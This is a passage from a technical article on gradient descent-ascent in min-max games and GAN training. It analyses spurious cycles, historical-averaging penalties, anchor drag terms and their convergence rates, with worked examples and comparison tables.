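where ε is a small positive number, x minimises and y maximises. In continuous time, x′ = −y and y′ = x + ε(y − y³). The squared distance from the origin, r², changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius r, the mean of y² is r²/2 and the mean of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8, so the net change over a lap is zero when r² = 4/3. Smaller circles grow and larger ones shrink. Nearly every starting point therefore leads to a cycle of radius about 1.15, and the only stationary point, the origin, is not on it. (Rescaling y turns this into the van der Pol oscillator, a classic model of self-sustaining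 oscillation in electrical circuits.)

Hsieh and colleagues prove that if an attracting cycle like this exists, simultaneous and alternating GDA, extragradient and several related methods converge to it with high probability, provided they start nearby and take small, shrinking steps. Extragradient solves the game xy exactly, but its inward pull weakens as the steps shrink, whereas the outward push from ε does not. With a constant step size η, the inward pull is stronger than the outward push near the origin only if η is larger than about ε.

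A method that escapes the cycle can still converge to a point that is bad for one player. At x = 0 the payoff is ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), which has a local minimum at y = 0, so the origin is the worst nearby position for the maximising player. In the experiments, Adam, its extragradient variant and consensus optimisation all avoided the cycle and converged to the origin.

With small constant steps, averaging the iterates also leads to the origin, because the cycle is symmetric about it. The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which x = 0 and y plays +1 or −1 with equal probability, earning ε/4. Averaging those two values gives 0, as in the two-point example. If y instead mixes over its values along the cycle, it earns ε/6 on average. The duality gap is therefore ε/4 for the averaged parameters and ε/12 for the mixture. The mixture is better but still isn't an equilibrium, because gradient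 steps don't guarantee low regret when the payoff isn't concave in y.

In the other example from Hsieh and colleagues, the game has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), surrounded by two cycles. The inner cycle repels the players and the outer one attracts them, so players who start outside the inner cycle don't reach the solution. The researchers also plotted running uniform averages and found that these can settle at points that aren't stationary. They add that such examples don't show that spurious cycles are the main cause of GAN failures. Whether large GANs have cycles of this kind was an open question when they wrote.

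### Games that are convex-concave in the outputs

The hope for neural networks is that their games have more structure than an arbitrary nonconvex game. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study "hidden bilinear" games, in which each player's parameters pass through a nonlinear function and the outputs then play a bilinear game. Take a game with two moves per player. Let f(θ) and g(ψ) be the probabilities that the players choose their first move, and let p and q be the values of f and g at equilibrium. Under continuous GDA,

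θ′ = −v·(slope of f at θ)·(g − q), ψ′ = v·(slope of g at ψ)·(f − p),

where v is a constant that depends on the payoffs.

From suitable starting points, the parameters go round a closed loop forever. If we divide the equation for ψ by the slope of g, the left side becomes the rate of change of a quantity that depends only on ψ. That quantity returns to its starting value after every lap, so the average of the output f over a lap is exactly its equilibrium value, p. The same argument works for g.

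Averaging θ may not recover the equilibrium, even when averaging the outputs does. Suppose f is a sigmoid of θ, the equilibrium is p = 0.25, and the player splits its time equally between f = 0.05 and f = 0.45. The outputs average 0.25. The corresponding values of θ are −2.94 and −0.20, and their mean gives f = 0.17.

Averaging the outputs doesn't always work either. Flokas and colleagues construct functions f and g with bad local optima, where training from a range of starting points converges to fixed points that aren't equilibria of the underlying game. When the iterates converge to such a point, their average does too.

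Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that the last iterate converges to a Nash equilibrium when both players are neural networks, without any averaging. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function.
- The payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, plus a term that is linear in each. An equilibrium must exist.
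- Each hidden layer has on the order of μ²n³/d units, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension and μ measures the strength of the convexity.
- The initial weights are small Gaussian draws. The product of the two layers' standard deviations is at most of order 1/√(d × width).
- The training inputs have unit length and are well spread out, and the players use alternating GDA with suitable fixed step sizes.

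The distance to equilibrium then shrinks exponentially fast, with high probability over the initial weights. The proof relies on the Jacobian of each network's outputs with respect to its weights. If the Jacobian's smallest singular value is well above zero, the weights can move the outputs in any direction, so the gradient is large whenever a player is far from its best response. If that value falls to zero, some outputs become unreachable and the guarantee no longer holds. Large width ensures that the value starts high and that the weights move too little for it to fall to zero.

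The required width is far larger than that of real networks. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, n³/d is 10 million hidden units. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 inputs each, it is about 40 billion. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis name the architecture as the main gap between their theory and practice, where networks are deep and have layers of fixed width.

The strong convexity is just as important as the width, because the strongly convex and concave terms pull the players toward the equilibrium, and the game xy has no such terms. The theorem doesn't cover the Wasserstein GAN, whose payoff is linear in both the discriminator's function and the generator's distribution. In the games that Flokas and colleagues studied, this kind of payoff produces endless cycles.

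## How does a pull toward the historical average damp the cycle?

Passive averaging leaves the live players circling. Historical averaging changes their updates so that they stop. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed it as one of several techniques for making GAN training converge. Each player adds this term to its cost:

‖θ − (1/t)·Σ θ[i]‖².

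Here θ is the player's own parameter vector, θ[i] is its value at step i, and the sum runs over the t steps so far. Each player updates this average, m, at every step with the running formula for a uniform average. If the player treats m as a constant when it differentiates, the gradient of the penalty is 2(θ − m). Each training step therefore moves θ by −η times the gradient of the original loss, plus −2η(θ − m), which points toward the average. The pull is −λ(θ − m), where λ is the drag strength. The 2016 formula has no coefficient in front of the penalty, so λ = 2.

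Other fields had the idea earlier. Dahl (2002), in *The Lagging Anchor Algorithm*, drew each player's strategy toward a weighted average of its earlier strategies to dampen oscillation, and tested this on a simplified poker game and an air combat game. In fluid dynamics, Espen Åkervik and colleagues introduced "selective frequency damping" in 2006, which adds a pull toward a running average of the flow to find steady flows that a simulation would never settle into by itself. Both methods give older values less weight in the average, while the 2016 rule weights all of history equally. This difference matters more than the strength of the pull.

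### Two motions on the game xy

In continuous time, GDA on xy is s′ = i·s. Adding the drag gives a pair of equations, one for the players and one for the anchor:

s′ = i·s − λ(s − m),
m′ = κ(s − m).

Here κ is a rate per unit of time, and one step of size η moves the anchor a fraction ηκ of the way to s. An EMA with decay β therefore has κ = (1 − β)/η. For example, η = 0.01 and β = 0.999 give κ = 0.1.

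For constant κ, look for solutions in which both s and m are multiples of e^(μt). The second equation becomes μm = κ(s − m), so m = κs/(μ + κ) and s − m = μs/(μ + κ). Putting this into the first equation gives

μ = i − λμ/(μ + κ), or μ² + (κ + λ − i)·μ − iκ = 0.

This quadratic has two roots, so the motion is a sum of two modes. When the averaging is slow (κ much smaller than 1), they are approximately

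- μ ≈ −λ + i, a fast mode that rotates at the original speed and dies at rate λ.
- μ ≈ κ(−1 + iλ)/(1 + λ²), a slow mode that dies at rate κ/(1 + λ²).

With λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the exact roots are −1.053 + 0.948i and −0.047 + 0.052i. The approximation gives −1 + i and −0.05 + 0.05i.

The fast mode is the original cycle, which now shrinks. The slow mode exists because the anchor isn't at the equilibrium either. Suppose λ = 1 and the anchor is at (1, 0), moving so slowly that we can treat it as fixed. The players spiral into (0.5, 0.5), where the game's push of (−0.5, 0.5) and the anchor's pull of (0.5, −0.5) cancel. This balance point is 0.71 from the equilibrium, closer than the anchor is. As the anchor moves toward the players, the balance point moves with it, and both spiral slowly into the origin.

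For a general λ, the balance point is s = λm/(λ − i), and its distance from the equilibrium is λ/√(1 + λ²) times the anchor's. With strong drag, the players stay very close to the anchor, so the anchor barely moves. At λ = 10, the balance point is only 0.5% closer to the equilibrium than the anchor is.

*GARIP* (2026) adds a running-average anchor to self-play in zero-sum games and finds the same structure in its linear analysis, with a fast mode that the anchor shrinks and a slow mode that belongs to the average. Because the same averaging rate applies to every coordinate, the analysis splits into a separate calculation for each cycle in the game.

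The cycle dies for every positive λ and constant κ, not only when averaging is slow. To see this, define an energy κ|s|² + λ|m|². Rotation doesn't change |s|, and the remaining terms combine into

(κ|s|² + λ|m|²)′ = −2κλ·|s − m|².

The energy falls whenever the players and the anchor are apart. They can stay together only at the equilibrium, because if they meet anywhere else, the game moves the players while the anchor stays still. You, Liu and Mallada (2024), in *A Unified Analysis of Saddle Flow Dynamics*, use a similar energy for a drag with λ = κ, and their result extends well beyond bilinear games. They describe the extra variables as a feedback that dissipates the energy that keeps the original dynamics from converging. The drag can be seen in the same way, as friction on motion relative to the anchor.

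A pull toward the historical average also acts like negative momentum. Since m′ = κ(s − m), the gap satisfies (s − m)′ = s′ − κ(s − m), so s − m is a fading sum of the players' recent velocities, and a pull of −λ(s − m) subtracts part of the recent motion. The 2021 paper *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes* uses the same equations and calls the method "Heavy Anchor" because it resembles Polyak's heavy-ball momentum with the sign reversed. The negative momentum that helped Adam in the experiments by Feng and colleagues has a memory of one or two steps, while an anchor's memory usually spans hundreds or thousands.

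### An anchor that never forgets

With a constant κ, the slow mode decays exponentially. The 2016 rule uses the uniform average, for which κ = 1/t, so the anchor becomes less and less responsive as training goes on. Substituting 1/t into the slow rate gives

|m|′/|m| ≈ −1/((1 + λ²)·t), so |m| shrinks like t^(-1/(1 + λ²)).

The players' distance from the equilibrium shrinks at the same rate. At the 2016 strength, λ = 2, this rate is t^(-1/5), so halving the distance takes 32 times as many steps. The equation with κ = 1/t also has an exact solution, which gives the distances for xy in continuous time when the players and the anchor both start at distance 1. At η = 0.1, a time of 100 means 1,000 steps.

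| Anchor | λ | Long-run rate | Time 100 | Time 1,000 | Time 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.5 | t^(-0.8) | 0.019 | 0.0030 | 0.0005 |
| Uniform | 1 | t^(-0.5) | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Uniform | 2 | t^(-0.2) | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Uniform | 5 | t^(-0.04) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| EMA, κ = 0.1 | 2 | exponential | 0.15 | 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁷⁰ |

A stronger pull toward the historical average damps the original cycle sooner but leaves a remainder that fades more slowly. With λ = 2, the cycle has almost vanished after one lap (6.3 units of time), but the players are still about 70% as far from the equilibrium as when they started. Because they have stopped circling, someone watching the losses could easily mistake this for convergence.

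Without a penalty, the passive uniform average would be within 0.002 of the equilibrium at time 1,000. With the 2016 penalty, the players are 0.26 from the equilibrium at that time and their average is slightly farther away, so on this game the penalty also makes the average less accurate. This result holds for exact gradients and for dynamics that don't spiral outward.

An EMA anchor avoids the problem because the weight it gives the starting point decays at a constant rate. Dahl proved exponential convergence for a subset of matrix games. In *Decentralized Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Lu and Schwartz give the lagging-anchor updates, which use the same factor for the pull of the anchor on the strategy and of the strategy on the anchor. In the notation here, λ = κ, a constant, so the calculation on xy also predicts exponential decay.

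### How strong should the drag be?

Setting λ = κ makes the quadratic easy to solve. Its roots are

μ = −λ + i/2 ± ½√(4λ² − 1).

Up to λ = ½, the square root is imaginary and both modes decay at rate λ. Above ½, the modes decay at different rates, and the slower rate is λ − √(λ² − ¼), which is 0.13 at λ = 1 and 0.06 at λ = 2. The best setting is λ = κ = ½, even if λ and κ are allowed to differ, and there the distance shrinks by a factor of about 23 per lap in the long run. If the game is ν·xy, the rotation is ν times as fast and the best values are both ν/2.

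In *Dissipative Gradient Descent Ascent Method*, Zheng, Loizou and colleagues (2024) arrived at an equivalent setting in discrete time. Their method adds a pull toward a moving average to simultaneous GDA. At each step, the players and the average each move toward the other by the same fraction ρ of the distance between them. For bilinear games, they recommend ρ = ½ and a step size of 1 divided by the largest singular value of the payoff matrix.

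On xy this means η = 1, a very large step. If the iterate and the average both start at the same point, at distance 1 from the equilibrium, the iterate's distance after t steps is exactly (t + 1)/2^(t/2). After 20 steps it is 0.02, while plain simultaneous GDA with the same step size would be at distance 1,024.

For a general payoff matrix, Zheng and colleagues prove that the squared distance shrinks by a fraction of at least about 1/(4c) per step, where c is the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. In 20 trials on random 10-by-10 games with c = 25, dissipative GDA needed fewer gradient evaluations than extragradient or optimistic GDA (a method that corrects each step using the previous gradient). Each method's step size came from its theory, which gave dissipative GDA steps four times as large as the other two. Part of its advantage may come from these larger steps,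 and tuned versions of the other two methods would have been a harder test.

A real game has many cycles of different speeds, and the same λ applies to all of them. With a uniform anchor, the component with rotation strength ν shrinks like t^(-ν²/(ν² + λ²)). For λ = 2 and ν = 0.1 the exponent is 1/401, so the component makes practically no progress. The 2016 rule therefore damps slow cycles least. An EMA anchor also damps them slowly, at a rate of κν²/(ν² + λ²), but that rate doesn't decline over time.

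Finite steps set limits on λ. For simultaneous GDA on xy with slow averaging, each step multiplies the fast mode by 1 − ηλ + iη, whose squared magnitude, (1 − ηλ)² + η², must be below 1. With η = 0.1, that requires λ between about 0.05 and 19.95. Below the lower limit, which is about η/2, the pull is too weak to cancel the overshoot that makes simultaneous GDA spiral outward. Above the upper limit, the players jump past the anchor and land farther away on the other side. The range is so wide that stability isn't much of a constraint, so the choice of λ should depend on the speed of the slow mode.

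### Instabilities that drag cannot damp

The drag also works in some games whose dynamics spiral outward even in continuous time. Suppose the game has eigenvalue γ = a + bi at the equilibrium, with a positive. If averaging is slow, the fast mode becomes γ − λ and the slow mode κγ/(λ − γ). Both decay exactly when

a < λ < (a² + b²)/a.

The pull strength λ must be large enough to overcome the outward growth, but not so large that the players stay close to the historical average and it drifts outward with them. If the instability doesn't rotate, then b = 0 and the lower and upper limits on λ both equal a, so no λ works. The method needs rotation because averaging an oscillation gives a good estimate of its centre. When the players move straight outward, their average is only an earlier point on their path.

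Jordi, Cotter and Sherwin (2013) tested this in fluid dynamics. Their paper, *Encapsulated formulation of the Selective Frequency Damping method*, simulated flow past a cylinder at a speed where the wake sheds vortices periodically and never becomes steady on its own. At the steady flow, the dominant eigenvalue has a growth rate of 0.130 and a rotation rate of 0.739. With λ = 1, they reached that steady flow using an averaging time 1/κ of either 1 or 2, though the shorter time needed about four times as many iterations. With an averaging time of 0.5, the oscillations weakened but never stopped, because the average followed the flow too closely to damp them fully.

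Then they searched numerically for the best settings and found λ = 0.439 and 1/κ = 3.20, about 20% faster than λ = 1 and 1/κ = 2. The quadratic for xy extends to this case. Its two roots coincide when κ = (|γ| − a)/2 and λ = κ + a, which gives λ = 0.440 and 1/κ = 3.22. These values are within 1% of the numerical ones, even though the simulated flow is nonlinear and has a very large number of variables. So the two-variable calculation is a decent guide when a single pair of eigenvalues causes the oscillation.

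Jordi and colleagues also showed that a very strong drag can prevent convergence, correcting an earlier belief that it would only slow it. In their scalar model with an averaging time of 20, some unstable eigenvalues that λ = 0.5 stabilises are unstable again at λ = 1.

Choosing the settings well requires the eigenvalues at the equilibrium, which are unknown until the equilibrium is found. In *An adaptive selective frequency damping method*, Jordi, Cotter and Sherwin (2014) addressed this by running the damped simulation for a while, estimating the dominant eigenvalue from the partly settled flow, resetting λ and κ accordingly, and repeating. In principle the same loop would work for a GAN, since Berard and colleagues were able to compute the leading eigenvalues of trained networks. But a GAN may have many comparable eigenvalues instead of one dominant pair, in which case no single setting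 would be close to the best for all of them.

### What drag does about noise

Minibatch noise makes the players on xy wander without limit, because the game has no inward pull. Drag supplies one. Take a noise variance of σ² per gradient, as before, and a small step size. The equations with constant κ then settle to a mean squared distance from the equilibrium of

(ησ²/(2λ))·(1 + κλ + κ²).

With η = 0.01, λ = 2 and κ = 0.1, the players stay at a typical distance of 0.055σ from the equilibrium, while extragradient's last iterate stays about σ away on this game however small the step is. Smaller steps bring the players closer under the drag because its pull is proportional to η, not η².

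Noise is another reason to prefer strong drag. At λ = 0.2 the typical distance is 0.16σ, about three times as large as with strong drag. But strong drag also makes the slow mode decay more slowly, so the best λ depends on whether the noise or the starting error dominates. The anchor fluctuates less than the players, at 0.023σ in the first example, so it makes sense to use drag during training and report the average at the end.

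Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, studied a different kind of noise in the game of matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match. In terms of each player's deviation from 50:50, the payoff is 4xy, so this is the game xy with rotation strength 4. The players see only each other's moves and must estimate the probabilities behind them. With lagging anchors, the noiseless dynamics converge, but the estimation noise keeps the strategies moving in irregular cycles around the equilibrium. If the two players use different learning settings, one of them can earn a positive average payoff from these fluctuations, although the equilibrium payoff is zero.

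### The 2016 toy game

Salimans and colleagues tested their rule on small continuous games but didn't analyse it mathematically. One of the games has the objective (f(x) − 1)(y − 1), where f(x) = x for negative x and f(x) = x² otherwise. One player controls x and the other controls y. The slope of f drops from 1 to 0 at x = 0, so the game isn't convex in x. Its only equilibrium is x = y = 1.

Gradient descent "fails by going into extended orbits", they report, and never approaches the equilibrium. It's possible to say exactly what the orbits are, at least for positive x and infinitely small steps. There the updates are x′ = −2x(y − 1) and y′ = x² − 1, and the quantity

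x²/4 − ½·ln x + ½(y − 1)²

never changes, which confines the players to a closed loop around (1, 1). Starting from (2, 1), they go round a loop on which x ranges from 0.28 to 2 and y from 0.10 to 1.90.

With historical averaging, the players found the equilibrium. Salimans and colleagues don't report how fast, but the linear analysis gives an estimate. Near (1, 1) the slope of f is 2, so the game behaves like 2xy, with rotation strength 2. At λ = 2 the exponent is 4/(4 + 4), so the distance should shrink like t^(-1/2). After a time of 100, it should be about 8% of its starting value, whereas on the plain game xy the same rule would still be at 42%. The doubled rotation makes this game a fairly favorable test. A distance of 8% looks like convergence on a plot, and the experiment couldn't have shown how much slower the rule is when the rotation is weaker.

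For image generation, the paper reports one comparison of Inception Scores, which is better evidence of whether the penalty helps real networks than of how it damps a cycle.

### Does the penalty change the game?

Adding a penalty to a loss normally moves the solution, as ordinary weight decay does by penalising the squared size of the parameters. In the game (x − 1)(y − 1), the equilibrium is (1, 1). If each player adds half the square of its own parameter to its loss, the equilibrium moves to (1, 0).

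The historical penalty doesn't change the game's stationary points, because its reference point moves with the players. If the players' parameters s converge to some point, their average m converges to the same point, so s − m goes to zero and the pull vanishes. The game's own gradients must also be zero there, or the players would keep moving, so the point is a stationary point of the original game. This argument works for both a uniform average and an EMA, and it doesn't need convexity. Conversely, if the players and their average start at the same stationary point, the players stay there because the gradients and the pull are both zero.

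For convex-concave games, You and colleagues prove the corresponding statement by treating the anchor as extra variables in a larger game. The larger game has the same saddle points as the original, with the anchor equal to the players' parameters. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with a penalty toward zero, which makes GDA converge but moves the equilibrium.

The argument fails if the anchor stops moving. Sanders and colleagues point out that anchors held at their initial positions permanently bias the strategies toward those positions. On xy, an anchor frozen at m leaves the players at the balance point λm/(λ − i). With the anchor at (1, 0) and λ = 2, they come to rest at (0.8, 0.4), a distance of 0.89 from the equilibrium, and further training does not bring them closer. The uniform average keeps moving, but its rate 1/t falls toward zero, which is why it is so slow.

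A frozen anchor is still useful if it is updated occasionally. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) holds the anchor fixed while the players settle near its stationary point, then moves the anchor there and repeats. On xy, each move multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by λ/√(1 + λ²). Getting ten times closer takes 21 moves at λ = 2 and only 3 at λ = 0.5, although at λ = 0.5 the players need about four times as long to settle between moves. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) describes the same pattern for games with hidden information, where a fixed perturbation converges only to an approximate Nash equilibrium and updating the anchor restores convergence to an exact one.

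Even with a moving anchor, the penalty's drag changes which stationary points attract the players. In the game from Hsieh and colleagues, xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), the origin repels the players and training ends on a cycle around it. The eigenvalues there have real part ε/2 and absolute value 1, so with slow averaging any λ between ε/2 and 2/ε makes the origin attracting. With ε = 0.1, that range runs from 0.05 to 20 and includes the 2016 value. The players would then settle at the game's only stationary point, which is also the worst nearby position for the maximising player. The penalty does not move this point, but plain GDA would have moved away from it.

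## What has been proved about training with a drag term?

The calculations on xy describe one linear game, in which a drag term damps the oscillation completely. Researchers have proved convergence for much wider classes of game, but with drag terms related to the 2016 penalty, not with the penalty itself. Some of these terms pull toward an exponential average, some toward a reference strategy that stays fixed for a while, and some toward the starting point.

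### Smoothed gradient descent-ascent

The theorems closest to GAN training let one player's loss be nonconvex. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, consider an objective that x minimises and y maximises. It can be any smooth function of x but has to be concave in y. Their method, which first appeared in 2020, adds the penalty (λ/2)·|x − m|² for x alone, where m is an exponential average of x. One step is

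xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η·(gradient in x at (xₜ, yₜ)) − ηλ·(xₜ − mₜ),
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η′·(gradient in y at (xₜ₊₁, yₜ)),
mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + κ·(xₜ₊₁ − mₜ).

The two players have step sizes η and η′, and κ is counted per step here. If κ = 1, the anchor equals x at the start of every step, so the pull is zero and the method is ordinary alternating GDA.

In this setting the drag also has to make up for the nonconvexity. Let ℓ be the smoothness constant, meaning that the gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. The objective then curves downward in x by at most ℓ, so a penalty with λ > ℓ outweighs the curvature and gives x exactly one best response for each y and m. The theorem requires a stronger penalty, λ > 3ℓ (p > 3L in the paper's symbols), and also limits the other parameters. With ℓ = 1 and λ = 4, η must be below 0.2, η′ below about 0.035, and κ at most 0.00023, which gives the anchor a memory of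 at least 4,300 steps.

The proof follows a single number that should fall at every step. Let K be the penalised objective at the current x, y and m. Let d be the lowest value x could reach against the current y, and let P be the value of the penalised game when both players play it perfectly with the anchor held still. The number is

K − 2d + 2P = (K − d) + (P − d) + P.

The first bracket is how much x could still gain, and the second measures how far y is from its best choice. Neither can be negative. P depends only on the anchor, and it falls as the anchor moves toward the solution of the penalised game. The total has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling by a fixed amount forever. If every step lowers it by an amount that depends on how far the players are from settling, they must eventually settle.

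The anchor moves toward the current x, which is the right direction only once y has finished adjusting. If the anchor moves too early, the total can rise. The number of steps needed therefore depends on how large the error in x can be when y has almost finished. For a general concave objective, Zhang and colleagues can only show that the square of this error is at most proportional to y's remaining distance. If y has 0.0001 left to go, x could still be off by about 0.01. The anchor then has to move very slowly, with κ proportional to ε², where ε is the gradient size at which we're willing to stop. Reaching that accuracy takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps.

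The bound is much better when x minimises the largest of finitely many functions, for example a model's loss on each of several groups of people, and y chooses the weights on them. Near a solution the error in x is then proportional to y's remaining distance, so κ can stay constant and the number of steps is of order 1/ε². No method that uses only gradients can improve on that order. For ε = 0.01, this means ten thousand steps instead of a hundred million, up to constants. The faster bound assumes that the iterates stay bounded and that, at a solution, every function with zero weight is strictly below the maximum.

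The game xy with y between −1 and 1 belongs to this class, since x minimises the larger of x and −x. It also shows why pulling on only one player can be better than pulling on both. If only x is pulled, towards an anchor held at m in the unrestricted game, the players settle at x = 0 and y = λm, because y keeps moving until x is zero. So x is exactly right even when the anchor is wrong. When the anchor is allowed to move, it decays at rate κ, without the factor 1 + λ² that slows it when both players have a drag term. The distance of a uniform average from the equilibrium eventually shrinks like λ|y₀|/t, where y₀ is the starting value of y. For λ = 2 and a start at distance 1, that is at most about 0.002 at time 1,000, against 0.26 when both players have a drag term.

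Zhang and colleagues tested their method by training a digit classifier to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs. The training loss fell below 0.2 after 5 epochs, while an earlier method for the same formulation took more than 14. Accuracy under the strongest attack was 94.5%, compared with 94.2% for the earlier method. They didn't run the same algorithm without the drag term, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the speed came from the drag.

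### Weaker conditions on y, and noisy gradients

A neural discriminator isn't concave in its weights, so neither of these results covers a GAN. Some condition on y is unavoidable, because in the worst case gradient methods need exponentially many steps to find even approximate local solutions of smooth games. Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, replace concavity with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

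|gradient in y|² ≥ 2μ·(best value y could reach − current value).

Under this condition, y's gradient is large whenever y is far from its best response, so y never gets stuck on a plateau or at a poor local maximum. The condition can hold even when the objective isn't concave, and some very wide neural networks satisfy it.

Let c = ℓ/μ, which is large when the problem is badly conditioned. These are the orders of the number of steps needed to reach gradients of size ε:

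| Method | Exact gradients | One noisy sample per gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternating GDA | c²/ε² | c⁴/ε⁴ |
| The same with the drag on x | c/ε² | c²/ε⁴ |

For c = 100, the drag term lowers the upper bound on gradient evaluations by a factor of 100 with exact gradients and, for small ε, by a factor of 10,000 with noisy ones. Both methods' figures are upper bounds, so plain GDA may do better in practice than its bound. When the objective is strongly concave in y, more complicated methods with three nested loops handle poor conditioning better than the drag does, needing √c/ε² evaluations, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

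The condition also fails on the motivating example, the unrestricted game xy. If x isn't zero, the y player can improve its payoff without limit while its gradient stays at x, so no positive μ works.

In the general concave case, earlier stochastic methods needed on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps with noisy gradients, compared with 1/ε⁴ for smoothed GDA with exact gradients. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, reduced the stochastic count to 1/ε⁴ when the loss is an average over a finite dataset. Their first method keeps a running estimate of each gradient. At each step, with a fixed probability, it recomputes the gradient on the whole dataset. Otherwise it takes a random sample, measures how much the gradient on that sample has changed since the last step, and adds the change to the estimate.

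The proof reuses K − 2d + 2P and adds the squared errors of the two gradient estimates. Those errors shrink whenever the method recomputes the full gradient and grow only as fast as the players move, so with small enough steps the new total still falls on average. The second method never needs the whole dataset at once, but it must store extra gradient information. Both methods require x and y to stay in bounded sets and a drag strength between 2ℓ and 4ℓ.

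### Friction as a design principle

Smoothed GDA gives x an anchor and leaves y alone. The dissipative GDA of Zheng and colleagues gives both players an anchor and updates everything at once. Its derivation starts from the energy of plain GDA on xy, the squared distance from the equilibrium. If we add an arbitrary correction u to each step, the energy becomes

(1 + η²)|s|² + 2·(s·u) + |u|² (plus a term of order η, which vanishes when u points along s).

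A correction of −ρs would stop the energy growing, but it relies on knowing that the equilibrium is at the origin. Zheng and colleagues therefore look for a correction that doesn't need this knowledge and disappears at the equilibrium, wherever it is. A filter that tracks s, such as a moving average m, loses energy by itself, and the correction −ρ(s − m) goes to zero when the players stop moving. With suitable settings, the combined energy of the players and their averages shrinks at a fixed rate.

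For bilinear games the update is a fixed matrix, so the proof amounts to computing its eigenvalues. That doesn't work for strongly convex-concave objectives because the gradient is nonlinear. Zheng and colleagues treat the gradient as an unknown component that satisfies a few inequalities, and find an energy that falls for every such component. If c is now the ratio of smoothness to strong convexity, the squared distance shrinks by a fraction of about 1/c per step. That fraction is 1/c² in the standard bound for plain GDA and 1/(4c) in the published bounds for extragradient and optimistic GDA.

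For bilinear games, where c is again the squared ratio of singular values, they prove a bound of 1/(4c) and list 1/(20c) for extragradient and 1/(128c) for optimistic GDA as the best published figures. Different researchers proved these bounds with different step sizes, and a small number can result from a loose proof.

For extragradient, we can check this directly. The factor 1 − η² + η⁴ from the game xy applies to each cycle of a bilinear game, with η multiplied by that cycle's singular value. Taking c = 25, as in their experiment, and counting gradient evaluations (extragradient uses two per step, dissipative GDA one), the slowest part of the squared error shrinks as follows:

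| Method | Step size × largest singular value | Shrinkage per gradient evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extragradient, as they ran it | 0.25 | 0.12% |
| Extragradient, tuned | 0.98 | 1.9% |
| Dissipative GDA, as they ran it (ρ = 0.5) | 1 | 1.0% |
| Dissipative GDA, tuned (ρ = 0.2) | 0.65 | 1.8% |

The large gap in Zheng and colleagues' experiment came from the small step size they used for extragradient. With tuned step sizes, the two methods perform about equally on bilinear games. That is still a respectable result for dissipative GDA, which is simpler and needs only one gradient per step, but it isn't the clear win the paper reports. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and leaves the stochastic case to future work.

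### A reference strategy that moves

Game theorists developed a similar method for games with a finite list of moves, in which they change the payoffs to pull a player toward a reference strategy. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) start from "follow the regularised leader", a family of rules, including multiplicative weights, that add up past payoffs. They prove that in zero-sum games with hidden information, such as poker, these rules can repeatedly return near their starting point instead of converging if the equilibrium gives every move some probability.

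The remedy subtracts λ·log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from a player's payoff for move a, where π is the player's strategy and ρ the reference, and adds the same amount to the opponent's payoff so that the game stays zero-sum. This makes a move less attractive if the player uses it more often than the reference does. On average, the subtraction lowers the player's payoff by λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This drag term measures distance between strategies, whereas the 2016 penalty measures distance between weights.

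With the changed payoffs, a measure of distance from the new game's equilibrium falls at a rate of at least λ times the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the current strategies. The distance can stop falling only when the strategies reach the equilibrium, so play converges. But a fixed reference shifts the equilibrium away from the original game's, as a frozen anchor does on xy.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a version of matching pennies in which the row player wins 1 if both play heads, wins 10 if both play tails, and loses 1 otherwise. At the true equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 11/13, or 0.846. Take λ = 1 and a reference that picks each side half the time. Solving the changed game gives 0.675 for the row player and 0.902 for the column player. Now make that solution the new reference and solve again:

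| Reference updates | Row player plays heads | Column player plays heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (first solution) | 0.675 | 0.902 |
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.915 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.834 |

The solutions spiral into the true equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues prove that this always works in monotone games, a class that includes all two-player zero-sum games. Each update reduces the total KL divergence from the true equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new reference and the old one, so the references can stop moving only at an exact equilibrium. The proof assumes that the players solve each changed game exactly before the reference moves, and it gives no rate. (DeepNash, a system for the board game Stratego, builds on this method.)

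### How fast does the last iterate converge?

Real learners can't solve each intermediate game exactly. They have to decide how long to train before moving the reference, and noise makes the decision harder. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, analyse gradient steps with a pull of −λ(π − anchor), for smooth monotone games in which each player's strategies form a bounded convex set. The reference σ becomes the current strategy at regular intervals, as before. Their change is to pull toward

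(k·σₖ + σ₁)/(k + 1),

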